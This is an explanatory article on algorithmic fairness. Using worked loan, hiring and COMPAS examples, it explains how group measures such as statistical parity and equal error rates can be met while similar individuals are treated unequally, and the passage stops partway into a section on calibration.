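# Group fairness and individual fairness: how equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment of similar applicants

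## Group measures and individual measures of fair selection

Group fairness and individual fairness are two standards for judging whether a procedure for selecting people, such as applicants for loans, jobs or university places, discriminates among them. A group measure compares a rate or an average between groups, such as the shares of men and women who get a loan. An individual measure compares particular applicants, and a single pair can be enough to show a violation. Either standard can apply to a human loan officer or to software, though most recent writing on them comes from machine learning.

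### One lender, twenty applicants

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from ten men and ten women and approves or denies each one. Real lenders also set the terms of a loan, but fairness research often leaves the terms out, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. This simplification makes the basic quantities easy to define. The notation for these quantities comes from *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018), which catalogues some twenty competing definitions of fairness.

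- G is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which the decision should not discriminate. Here it is sex, m or f. In employment, credit and housing the law specifies these characteristics; elsewhere somebody has to decide which ones count.
- X stands for the relevant attributes, the other facts about an applicant that may properly bear on the decision. To keep the table small, savings will be the only one. (Verma and Rubin use X more loosely, for everything on the application besides G, whether or not it ought to count.)
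- d is the decision: 1 if the bank lends, 0 if it refuses.
- Y is the actual outcome: 1 if the applicant repays, or would have repaid given the chance, and 0 otherwise.

Many lenders also estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, called the score S, and lend to everyone whose score is above a cut-off. This bank's cut-off is 0.67. Savings are in thousands of dollars.

| Man | Savings | S | d | Y | Woman | Savings | S | d | Y |
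| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 14 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | W1 | 11 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| M2 | 12 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | W2 | 9 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| M3 | 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | W3 | 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| M4 | 9 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | W4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| M5 | 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | W5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| M6 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | W6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| M7 | 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | W7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
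| M8 | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | W8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M9 | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | W9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | W10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Y values for the eleven rejected applicants are invented. In practice nobody would know whether these applicants would have repaid, because a bank learns that only by lending to people. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this gap as "selective labels." It affects some of the measures below more than others.

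### The standard group measures

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. **Statistical parity**, also called demographic parity, requires the same selection rate in every group. The bank lends to 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, so its selection rates are 0.6 and 0.3 and it does not satisfy statistical parity. Statistical parity is the only standard measure that requires no information about Y.

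Error-rate measures take into account whether each applicant would repay (Y). The **true positive rate** is the share of applicants who get a loan among those who would repay. The bank lends to four of the six men who would repay and two of the three women who would, so the rate is two thirds for both sexes and the bank passes on this measure. The **false positive rate** is the share who get a loan among those who would not repay. It is 2 of 4 for men (0.5) and 1 of 7 for women (0.14). Researchers call equality of the first rate "equal opportunity" and equality of both rates "equalized odds". Calculating either rate requires knowing Y for everyone, including the people the bank refused.

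**Precision** (also "positive predictive value") is the share of people given loans who repay them. It is again two thirds for each group, 4 of 6 men and 2 of 3 women. Equal precision is called "predictive parity". **Calibration** extends the comparison to every score, above or below the cut-off, and requires that among applicants with the same score, the same share of each group would repay. This holds at 0.67 but not at 0.33, where two of the three men would repay but only one of the three women. A stricter version requires the share to match the score itself. At 0.33, the women's share matches, but the men's is twice the score.

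So the bank passes on two counts and fails on three. A better choice of cut-off would not have rescued it, because the groups differ in their base rates, the overall share of people who would repay. Write p for that share. For every borrower who repays there are (1 − precision) / precision who do not, and the borrowers who repay make up a fraction p × (true positive rate) of the group. Dividing by the share who would not repay gives

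false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

With p = 0.6 for the men, the false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.5, and with p = 0.3 for the women, it is 0.43 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.14, as counted above. Two groups with the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the lender never lends to anyone who defaults or never lends to anyone who repays.

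This arithmetic underlies the best-known public dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a score that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Two sets of researchers then proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both standards when base rates differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls the controversy pivotal in framing later debates.

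Verma and Rubin ran the same checks on real records, a German data set that classes 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. They trained a logistic regression, a common statistical model that turns attributes into a probability, and included sex as an input. Since the data contain no single women, they compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. In the table, P means probability, Y = 1 means a good recorded credit rating, and each measure requires the quantity shown to be equal for the two sexes.

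| Measure | Quantity | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | P(d = 1 given G) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Equal true positive rates | P(d = 1 given Y = 1 and G) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Equal false positive rates | P(d = 1 given Y = 0 and G) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Equal precision | P(Y = 1 given d = 1 and G) | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Calibration at S = 0.1 | P(Y = 1 given S and G) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Calibration at S = 0.7 | P(Y = 1 given S and G) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

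The invented bank copies this pattern. Verma and Rubin counted the six-point gap in selection rates as a failure and the one-point gap in precision as a pass. That is sensible, but the definitions don't specify how large a gap must be to matter.

### Similar treatment

An individual measure starts from X and rests on the principle of similar treatment: people who are alike in the respects relevant to a decision should be treated alike. A comparison between two people is therefore only as reliable as the list of relevant attributes. M6 and W4 each have $6,000 in savings, but the bank lent to him and refused her. If only savings matter, the bank treated similar applicants differently. If income should also count, and hers is much lower than his, the pair does not show that it did.

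Few applicants are exactly alike, so the principle needs a measure of how similar they are. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) assume a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between any two applicants for a particular decision. They then require that the two applicants' chances of each result differ by no more than that distance (the Lipschitz condition). They want the metric to be public and open to dispute, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it.

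*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) traces the principle to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that quarrels start "when either equals have and are awarded unequal shares, or unequals equal shares". His rule is a proportion with at least four terms, two persons and two shares. As person A is to person B, so share C should be to share D (passage reproduced in Lee, *Aristotle on Distributive Justice*). Two equal persons get equal shares because their ratio is one to one, and a person with twice the merit of another should get twice as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view formal proportionalism and also finds it in Plato's *Laws*.

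The rule is formal in that it does not define merit. Aristotle writes that everyone agrees awards should follow merit, but democrats mean free status by it, supporters of oligarchy mean wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy mean excellence. A bank that picks savings over income as the test of a good borrower is also choosing a definition of merit.

Group measures can also rest on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. One side could hold that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, and the other that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. Both sides tested these claims with group rates, whereas an individual measure compares one applicant with another.

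### Where the distinction came from

Most of these measures are older than research on fairness in machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and people immediately began to ask whether the tests that employers and colleges used were discriminatory. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the burst of technical work that followed from roughly 1966 to 1976.

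Research on fair selection included an individual criterion from the start. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of getting it. He recognized that this is difficult to apply, because an employer can observe whether someone succeeds after being hired, but nobody can observe a probability of success. In the same year T. Anne Cleary, who worked on educational tests, proposed a group criterion, under which a test is biased against a group if a single prediction line fitted to everyone consistently underpredicts how well that group's members perform.

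Comparing rates between groups became the main approach in the 1970s. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. (The bank above passes, with 6 over 6 for men and 3 over 3 for women.) He also noticed that a standard based on predictions for individuals and a standard based on the distribution of results in two groups "will always be in conflict", some forty years before computer scientists took up the same question. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal precision that year without endorsing it. By 1976 Petersen and Novick had considered what is now called equalized odds. The work then mostly stopped. In 2001 Cole called its results disappointing because it had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair.

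Official US guidelines on hiring have included a comparison of selection rates since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, which is still in the EEOC (2024) text, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio would be 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, although under the guidelines a gap based on so few applicants may not be evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, a description that fits the 1978 guidelines.

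Data-mining researchers returned to the subject in the late 2000s. In 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini searched databases for discriminatory decision rules. A year later, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which is a measure of statistical parity. In a 2012 conference paper, Dwork and colleagues wrote that statistical parity "speaks to group fairness rather than individual fairness", and they based their own framework on treating similar people similarly. Hutchinson and Mitchell show that Guion's criterion is a special case of this framework, provided one accepts that "probability of success on the job" is a meaningful quantity.

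Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe group and individual fairness as the dominant notions of fairness in the literature and review methods that try to serve both. They also find that individual measures remain much rarer in practice. Anyone with a system's decisions, the outcomes and a column for sex or race can compute the group measures, but to compute an individual measure, someone must first specify which applicants are similar.

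Not all authors distinguish group fairness from individual fairness in the same way. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, define group fairness as similar outcomes for protected groups when other factors are equal, which brings some of X into the comparison. A system can pass this test and fail the test of equal selection rates, or the reverse. Verma and Rubin's model failed on selection rates but passed when they compared men and women with the same credit amount, credit history, employment and age. *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (2025) accepts the usual division but adds a third notion, on the ground that people judge their own treatment against that of the friends and colleagues they can see.

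## Equal selection rates from different procedures: the loan example

A bank can satisfy statistical parity while using a different method to pick borrowers from each group, because the measure doesn't restrict how the bank chooses within a group.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary loan program. The program takes an applicant's name, age, race (green or purple), income, savings, employment status and requested amount, and returns yes or no. It lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The usual group score is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, here 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, which is perfect.

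Verma and Rubin retold the example a year later with a lender that chooses men at random but picks the women with the most savings. Before either version, Dwork and colleagues described an advertiser that selects random members of a minority instead of the qualified ones. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, imagined a lender that accepts qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. They added that this can happen unintentionally when the lender has little or no past data on one of the groups. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) moves the example to hiring and reverses the groups, which does not change the logic. Its company selects men rigorously and women indiscriminately, and hires 35% of each.

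### One hundred applicants from each group

Suppose 100 purple and 100 green people apply for loans, and savings are the only relevant attribute. The two groups have the same distribution of savings, so the richest purple applicant has as much as the richest green applicant, and so on down the list. The table shows each kind of applicant's chance of getting a loan.

| Applicants | Share of each group | Chance if purple | Chance if green | Purple minus green | Difference × share |
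| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 30 savers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | −0.21 |
| Other 70 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.21 |
| Whole group | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

On average, 9 of the 30 purple loans go to top savers and 21 go to other people, while all 30 green loans go to top savers. Being purple therefore lowers a top saver's chance of a loan by 70 percentage points and raises anyone else's by 30. Weighted by the share of applicants they affect, these differences are −0.21 and +0.21. They cancel because, when two groups have the same savings, the weighted differences add up to the gap between the selection rates, which the bank has set to zero.

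Galhotra and colleagues proposed the causal discrimination score to detect this kind of case. It is the share of all possible applications whose outcome changes when only the protected attribute changes. A tester can measure it by submitting applications, changing the race on each and submitting them again.

Their definition assumes a program that always gives the same answer to the same application. For a program that uses a lottery, we can calculate the expected score. Changing a top saver from green to purple replaces a guaranteed loan with a 30% chance of one, so the answer changes with probability 0.7. For everyone else, it changes with probability 0.3. Top savers are 30% of applicants, so the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

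Suppose the bank instead drew lots for both groups, giving all 200 applicants the same 30% chance. Race would then make no difference to anyone's chance of a loan. But a tester who changed an applicant's race and ran a fresh draw would see the answer change with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, the same as for the loan program, purely because of the second draw. For random procedures, it is better to measure the absolute difference between each applicant's chance as purple and as green, then average across applicants. By this measure, the loan program still scores 0.42 and the lottery for everyone scores 0.

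### Who can complain, and of what

The purple top savers have the clearest complaint, because each had a 30% chance of a loan that a green applicant with the same savings was certain to get. On average, 21 of the 30 get no loan. They can also object that the bank gave them the same chance as purple applicants with hardly any savings, which in Aristotle's terms is giving equal shares to unequals.

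The 70 green applicants with smaller savings have a different complaint. If savings are a good test of a borrower, they had no claim to a loan, but purple applicants with the same savings had no claim either and still got a 30% chance of one.

The green applicants with the most savings all got loans, and the purple applicants with smaller savings got a chance that the green rule would have denied them. That chance might not benefit them, since a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than an applicant the bank turned away. So both groups include people who did badly because of their race and people who did well because of it, and a group total combines them.

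All of this assumes that savings are relevant. If they are not, the 200 applicants are all alike, and the lottery is easier to defend than the rest of the procedure. The applicants with the main complaint are then the 70 green applicants whom the bank rejected outright for an irrelevant reason.

### The argument and its premises

The example supports a general argument, which has four premises.

1. A group measure depends only on each person's group, the decision and, for some measures, the outcome.
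2. Two procedures with the same statistics on these points therefore get the same verdict.
3. Two such procedures can differ in whether they treat similar applicants similarly.
4. That difference matters morally.

If all four are true, a procedure can pass a group measure and still be unfair to some of the people it judges.

Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the decision (or score), the protected attribute and the outcome. Such measures fit the opening premise, and they include statistical parity and the error-rate measures. Hardt and colleagues see this partly as a strength, because outsiders often cannot obtain the formula or the data behind a score, and because judging individual attributes requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions. However, the premise is not true of every comparison between groups. Verma and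 Rubin write only that statistical definitions "largely" ignore the other attributes, and their comparison of otherwise similar men and women takes several of them into account. The argument therefore applies to the standard measures, but it may not fully apply to a measure that holds relevant attributes fixed.

Two procedures with the same selection rates necessarily get the same verdict from a test that uses only those rates, even if they treat similar applicants differently. For example, the loan program and a bank that lends to the top 30 savers in each group both select 30% of each group, but only the bank gives people with equal savings equal chances.

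The example is weaker against measures that use outcomes. If people with more savings repay more often, purple borrowers will default more often than green ones, and an error-rate measure could detect that. Extending the argument to those measures requires a pair of procedures that also match on outcomes, which Hardt and colleagues constructed.

- A profiling lender has a measure of each applicant's financial activity, plus a marker of group membership such as the language spoken at home. Repayment is more common in one group, so the lender can predict better by adding points for members of that group and subtracting points for everyone else.
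- A wealth lender scores applicants on wealth alone. Average wealth differs between the groups, but among people of equal wealth, group makes no difference to repayment.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that, for both lenders, an applicant with score R repays with odds of e^(2R) to 1, regardless of group. Within each group, the scores have the same distribution for both lenders, so no test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the lenders. Yet the profiling lender gives different scores to two people with the same financial activity, while the wealth lender gives the same score to any two people of equal wealth.

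Even the applicants' attributes would not show which explanation is correct. In this example, wealth equals financial activity plus the group marker, so the same data fit both explanations and someone has to decide what the attributes mean. The match depends on carefully chosen distributions, so the example proves that such pairs exist, but not how often anything close to one occurs.

People can reasonably disagree about the moral premise. Galhotra and colleagues write that discrimination in their sense "is not necessarily bad", since a program that recognises pictures of cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. Their score measures whether an attribute changes the decision, and whoever runs the test has to judge whether the attribute should affect it.

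The premise seems hard to deny in the case of race and loans. A purple woman with large savings gains nothing when the bank lends to a purple stranger with small savings, so his loan does not make up for her rejection. This is a reply to a critic who might say that fairness between groups is only about how many loans each group receives, and that purple applicants received their 30.

The bank's reasons affect how much it is to blame. If it draws lots because it has no reliable records of purple applicants' savings, the remedy is better records. Whatever the reason, a purple applicant has a 0.3 chance of a loan when a green applicant with the same savings would be certain to get one. Someone who rejects the moral premise can still accept the other three premises, and therefore the narrower conclusion that equal selection rates do not prove similar treatment.

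### Splitting the gap between selection rates

In the loan example, the two groups have identical savings. Real groups usually differ in relevant attributes, so a gap in selection rates can arise because the procedure treats similar people differently or because the groups contain different proportions of strong applicants.

A little algebra separates these. For each combination of relevant attributes x, let m(x) be the chance that a man with those attributes is successful and w(x) the chance for a woman. Let M(x) be the share of the men who have attributes x, and W(x) the share of the women. The men's selection rate is the sum of M(x)m(x) over all x, and the women's is the sum of W(x)w(x). Now add and subtract the sum of W(x)m(x), which is the selection rate women would have if the procedure treated them as it treats men. The result is

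men's rate − women's rate = Σ W(x) [m(x) − w(x)] + Σ m(x) [M(x) − W(x)].

The sum containing m(x) − w(x) measures different treatment of similar applicants, while the sum containing M(x) − W(x) measures differences in the make-up of the groups.

These two parts can cancel. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are strong candidates. The firm hires all 40 strong men, 40 of the 60 strong women and nobody else, so both selection rates are 40%. A strong man's chance of being hired was 1 and a strong woman's was 2/3. The unlike-treatment part is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.20, which corresponds to the 20 strong women rejected out of 100 female applicants. The make-up part is 1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.20, so the total is zero.

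If the firm had hired every strong applicant, it would have treated similar applicants alike, with selection rates of 40% for men and 60% for women. It would then have failed a check for equal selection rates, which it passes when it rejects 20 strong women. It would also have fallen short of the four-fifths threshold in US hiring guidelines, since 40% is only two thirds of 60%.

The size of each part depends on which group supplies the weights. Weighting unequal treatment by the men's attributes gives 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13 points, and the make-up part becomes −13 points, so the two still cancel. A claim that discrimination accounts for a certain number of points in a gap therefore depends on this choice of weights.

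Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, divide the gap further by cause. A direct effect is the change in the decision when the applicant's sex changes and everything else stays the same, so it corresponds roughly to unlike treatment. An indirect effect runs through attributes that sex influences, and a spurious effect comes from causes shared by the protected attribute and the decision. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) credits a decomposition of this kind to Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) and uses it to set the standard that any part of the gap not covered by business necessity should be zero.

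In a simplified model of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences, which admit 80% of applicants. The rest apply to the arts and humanities, which admit 10%. The university ignores gender, but it admits 59% of the men and 45% of the women because more men apply to the sciences. Plečko and Bareinboim compare this with an imaginary university that ignores the choice of department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 14 points in both cases, but at the imaginary university it comes entirely from gender.

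Someone who looked at the four rates, and not just the gaps, could tell these two universities apart. But a university that admitted 59% of men and 45% of women in every department would match the gender-blind one's overall admission rates for both men and women.

Measuring unlike treatment separately can still miss it, because the measure is an average in which opposite effects can cancel. In the loan example, the effects sum to −0.21 + 0.21 = 0. Plečko and Bareinboim give a similar case in which a start-up uses gender in opposite ways for two age groups. Women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to get the job among younger applicants, and 20 points more likely among older ones. Half of the applicants are young, so the average direct effect of gender is zero. Collecting more data would not change this, because the effects cancel in the hiring procedure itself.

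### How the group score relates to the causal score

Every application whose outcome changes adds to the causal discrimination score, so differences in opposite directions do not cancel. Galhotra and colleagues proved that the group score never exceeds the causal score when both are computed over all possible applications.

If a program has no lottery and we count every combination of the other attributes exactly once for each race, the two groups have the same make-up, so differences in make-up no longer contribute to the gap. For each combination, we subtract the green applicant's decision from the purple applicant's. The result is +1 if only the purple applicant gets the loan, −1 if only the green applicant does, and 0 if race makes no difference. The group score is the absolute value of the average of these numbers, and the causal score is the average of their absolute values. Opposite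 signs cancel in the group score but not in the causal score, so the group score is never larger than the causal score.

Suppose there are ten combinations, and race changes the decision in five of them, three times in favour of purple applicants and twice in favour of green ones. The group score is (3 − 2) / 10 = 0.1, and the causal score is 5 / 10 = 0.5. The two scores are equal only when race always favours the same group. A group score of 0.3 therefore means that the causal score is at least 0.3, but a group score of 0 does not rule out a high causal score. With more than two groups, the same reasoning applies to the pair with the highest and lowest selection rates.

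The result depends on counting every combination equally, but real applicants are not spread evenly across the combinations. Suppose older people tend to have larger savings and a program bases its decisions on savings alone. Changing the age on an application never changes the decision, so the causal score for age is 0. If 60 of 100 older applicants and 30 of 100 younger ones have enough savings, the group score is 0.3. When a tester computes a score on a restricted set of applications, such as those from a bank's actual customers, Galhotra and colleagues call it "apparent" discrimination.

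In a real case of this kind, Amazon used software in 2016 to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race explicitly, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often while including every neighbourhood around them. Politicians and residents in Massachusetts, New York and Illinois protested, and Amazon reversed course within days. A causal score of 0 for race would hardly have satisfied the protesters, because they objected to the pattern of results.

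Counting applications equally can also distort the causal score, because it gives unemployed 20-year-olds with very large savings as much weight as the kinds of people who actually apply for loans. If a program used race only for types of applicants who almost never occur, its score would overstate the effect on real people. Restricting the test to realistic applications avoids this, but the group score is then no longer guaranteed to be the smaller of the two.

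### Three earlier cases against statistical parity

The loan program uses race openly. Dwork and colleagues had earlier described three cases in which statistical parity holds but the result is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view. Not all of these cases involve a separate rule for each group.

"Fairness Through Awareness" calls one case "reduced utility". Suppose a minority's culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the majority does the opposite. An organisation that wants talented people, but knows only the majority's habits, recruits people with a background in economics. It may take the same share of both groups but select the most talented members of the majority and the less talented members of the minority.

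Talented minority engineers lose out here, although the organisation applied the same rule to everyone. Changing the group listed on an application would not change the decision, so the causal discrimination score is 0. The case shows a weakness in that score as well as in statistical parity. The relevant comparison is between people with similar talent, who can have very different applications.

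Another case is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that their poor results will justify later discrimination. Dwork and colleagues call this "senseless" but point out that statistical parity permits it. A less malicious firm could produce the same bad record by picking minority members at random, as the loan program does.

Suppose 90% of top savers repay their loans and 50% of other people do. The 30 green borrowers are all top savers, so on average 27 of them (90%) repay. The 30 purple borrowers are 9 top savers and 21 others, so on average about 19 of them (62%) repay. A bank that compared the two records would conclude that purple customers are worse risks, even though the two groups had identical savings to begin with.

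Dwork and colleagues add that something similar apparently happens with job interviews. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones, who might compete for the job. If so, the firm meets its interview numbers and the minority candidates do badly at the next stage. The evidence is thin, because their source is a 2011 private communication from Tal Zarsky, and they name no firms and give no figures.

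The remaining case, subset targeting, is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for the smaller groups within it. An advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of the minority and the majority, but choose minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are very unlikely to. A click is then a strong sign that the person belongs to the minority.

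Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that when statistical parity holds exactly, a person's result gives no information about which group they belong to. This is one of parity's attractions, but the protection does not extend to subgroups. Suppose that one in ten people with HIV has AIDS, and that an advertiser puts everyone with AIDS into a category along with a random tenth of HIV-negative people. Parity holds between HIV-positive and HIV-negative people, because 10% of each group enters the category. The advertiser can then refuse to do business with anyone in the category, excluding every person with AIDS while losing only a tenth of its HIV-negative customers.

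## Whether stricter or finer group measures solve the problem

Statistical parity is the simplest group measure, so the loan example may show only that it was the wrong measure to use. One that took repayment into account, or compared smaller groups, might have exposed the bank's unequal treatment of similar applicants. This objection is partly right, but how far it holds depends on the measure.

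### Equal error rates

Suppose, as before, that 90% of top savers and 50% of other people would repay a loan. In each group of 100 applicants, 62 would repay, 27 of them top savers. In the green group, the bank lends to all 27 of these top savers and none of the other 35, so the true positive rate is 27/62, or 0.44. The purple lottery picks 30% of all applicants, so its true positive rate is 0.30 on average. The bank therefore fails a test of equal true positive rates. It also fails a test of equal false positive rates, which are 3/38 (0.08) for green applicants and 0.30 for purple ones.

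This works only because savings predict repayment. If everyone were equally likely to repay, both true positive rates would be 0.30 and the bank would pass.

The bank could also keep its lottery and equalise true positive rates by raising each purple applicant's chance from 0.30 to 0.44. A purple top saver's chance would still be less than half a green top saver's. Equal true positive rates also don't limit how many unqualified people are accepted. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give a hiring example in which an employer accepts half of the qualified applicants of each sex, along with 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women.

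The natural response is to require several measures at once. The same survey has a table of ten applicants that passes all the usual ones together. Here Y = 1 marks an applicant the employer should hire, and d = 1 marks one it accepts. (The original also lists age and marital status.)

| Applicant | Education | Experience | Y | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Female 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
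| Female 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female 4 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Female 5 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Male 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Male 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Male 3 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Male 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Male 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Counting the rows gives the following.

| Measure | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| True positive rate | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
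| Precision | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Accuracy (share of correct decisions) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The rates match because the employer made the same mix of decisions for each sex: one correct acceptance, two mistaken acceptances, one correct rejection and one mistaken rejection. Any measure calculated from these four counts must match too.

Yet the employer rejected Female 4, who has the most education and more experience than everyone except Female 5 and Male 3. It accepted Male 3, whose record is almost the same as hers, and three people with an education of 8 and an experience of 2.

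Nine of the ten decisions fit the simple rule of accepting anyone with an experience of 2 or more. The exception is Female 4, and the employer passes all three comparisons with the men because it wrongly rejected her. If it had applied the rule to her, the women's selection rate would have been 4 of 5, their true positive rate 2 of 2 and their precision 2 of 4, and it would have failed all three.

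A larger sample would not help. If we copied every row a thousand times, all the rates would stay the same and the employer would be rejecting a thousand women like Female 4. But the table is invented, so we can't use it to estimate how often real systems behave like this.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) produced a similar result from real records in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, and supposed that a court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They then made the predictions for Black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger pools and assigning each person the average risk of their pool.

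This lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, but it left the predictions for Black defendants barely better than chance. The probability that a random reoffender had a higher score than a random non-reoffender fell from 0.76 to 0.57, where coin tosses would give 0.5. The Black defendants whom the court would still detain were "simply unlucky", in Corbett-Davies and Goel's words, rather than the riskiest. Much as in the loan program, one group would get careful estimates and the other something like a lottery.

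Unequal error rates do not prove different treatment either, because differences in base rates also produce them. In the same data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences, so a court that applied the same cut-off to everyone would still have different error rates for each group. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the error rates depend on people far from the cut-off as well as those near it.

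### Equal rates among similar applicants

Another reply is to compare selection rates only among applicants who share the same relevant attributes. This is conditional statistical parity. For every combination of attributes x, it requires

P(d = 1 given X = x and G = m) = P(d = 1 given X = x and G = f).

The loan program fails conditional statistical parity because it treats green and purple top savers differently. This measure requires the difference between groups to be zero at every x, so opposite differences cannot cancel as they did in the decomposition.

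Makhlouf and colleagues argue that it can still hide unfair treatment. They describe four applicants with the same education (8), experience (2), age (26) and marital status (single).

| Applicant | d |
| --- | --- |
| Female 1 | 0 |
| Female 2 | 1 |
| Male 1 | 1 |
| Male 2 | 0 |

Half of the women and half of the men get the job, so conditional statistical parity holds. But Female 1 got a worse outcome than Male 1, and Female 2 got a better outcome than Male 2. Makhlouf and colleagues count these as two violations that cancel each other out.

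The example is weaker than it looks. Female 1 and Female 2 have the same sex and attributes, so a fixed rule applied to the recorded attributes must produce the same result for both. The pattern can arise only if the employer draws lots, decides inconsistently or uses information that is not in the record. If the employer tossed a fair coin for all four applicants, they had the same chance and none of them can complain of sex discrimination.

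A fixed rule gives the same decision to everyone of the same sex with attributes x, so each sex's selection rate at x is either 0 or 1, and equal rates mean equal decisions. Conditional statistical parity is therefore as strict as comparing individuals who differ only in sex, provided that x includes every attribute the rule uses apart from sex and both sexes appear at each x.

Whether the test works depends on which attributes the tester holds fixed. If the tester leaves out an attribute that the rule uses, opposite effects can again cancel out. For example, the start-up in the previous section used gender in opposite ways for two age groups, so it could pass a test that ignored age. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a decision maker could game the test through the choice of attributes, and they recommend that experts in the field or in the law make that choice.

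The case of Female 4 shows a different limit. The employer in the ten-applicant table passes a test that holds education and experience fixed, because the only combination of education and experience shared by both sexes is 8 and 2, and the employer accepted everyone who had it. Female 4 has 12 and 8, and no man does, so there is no man to compare her with.

A tester could avoid this by grouping applicants into bands, such as everyone with an experience of 8 or more. The employer accepted one of the two women in that band and the only man, so it fails the test. But whoever sets the bands has to decide which applicants count as similar, as an individual measure also requires.

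Exact matches also become rarer as the list of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Morgenstern and Roth (2021) point out in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* that when many combinations are possible, a data set will contain few or no examples of any particular one.

### Calibrated scores

A lender that uses scores can also try to satisfy calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. But scores can be calibrated even if the lender doesn't use all the information it has.

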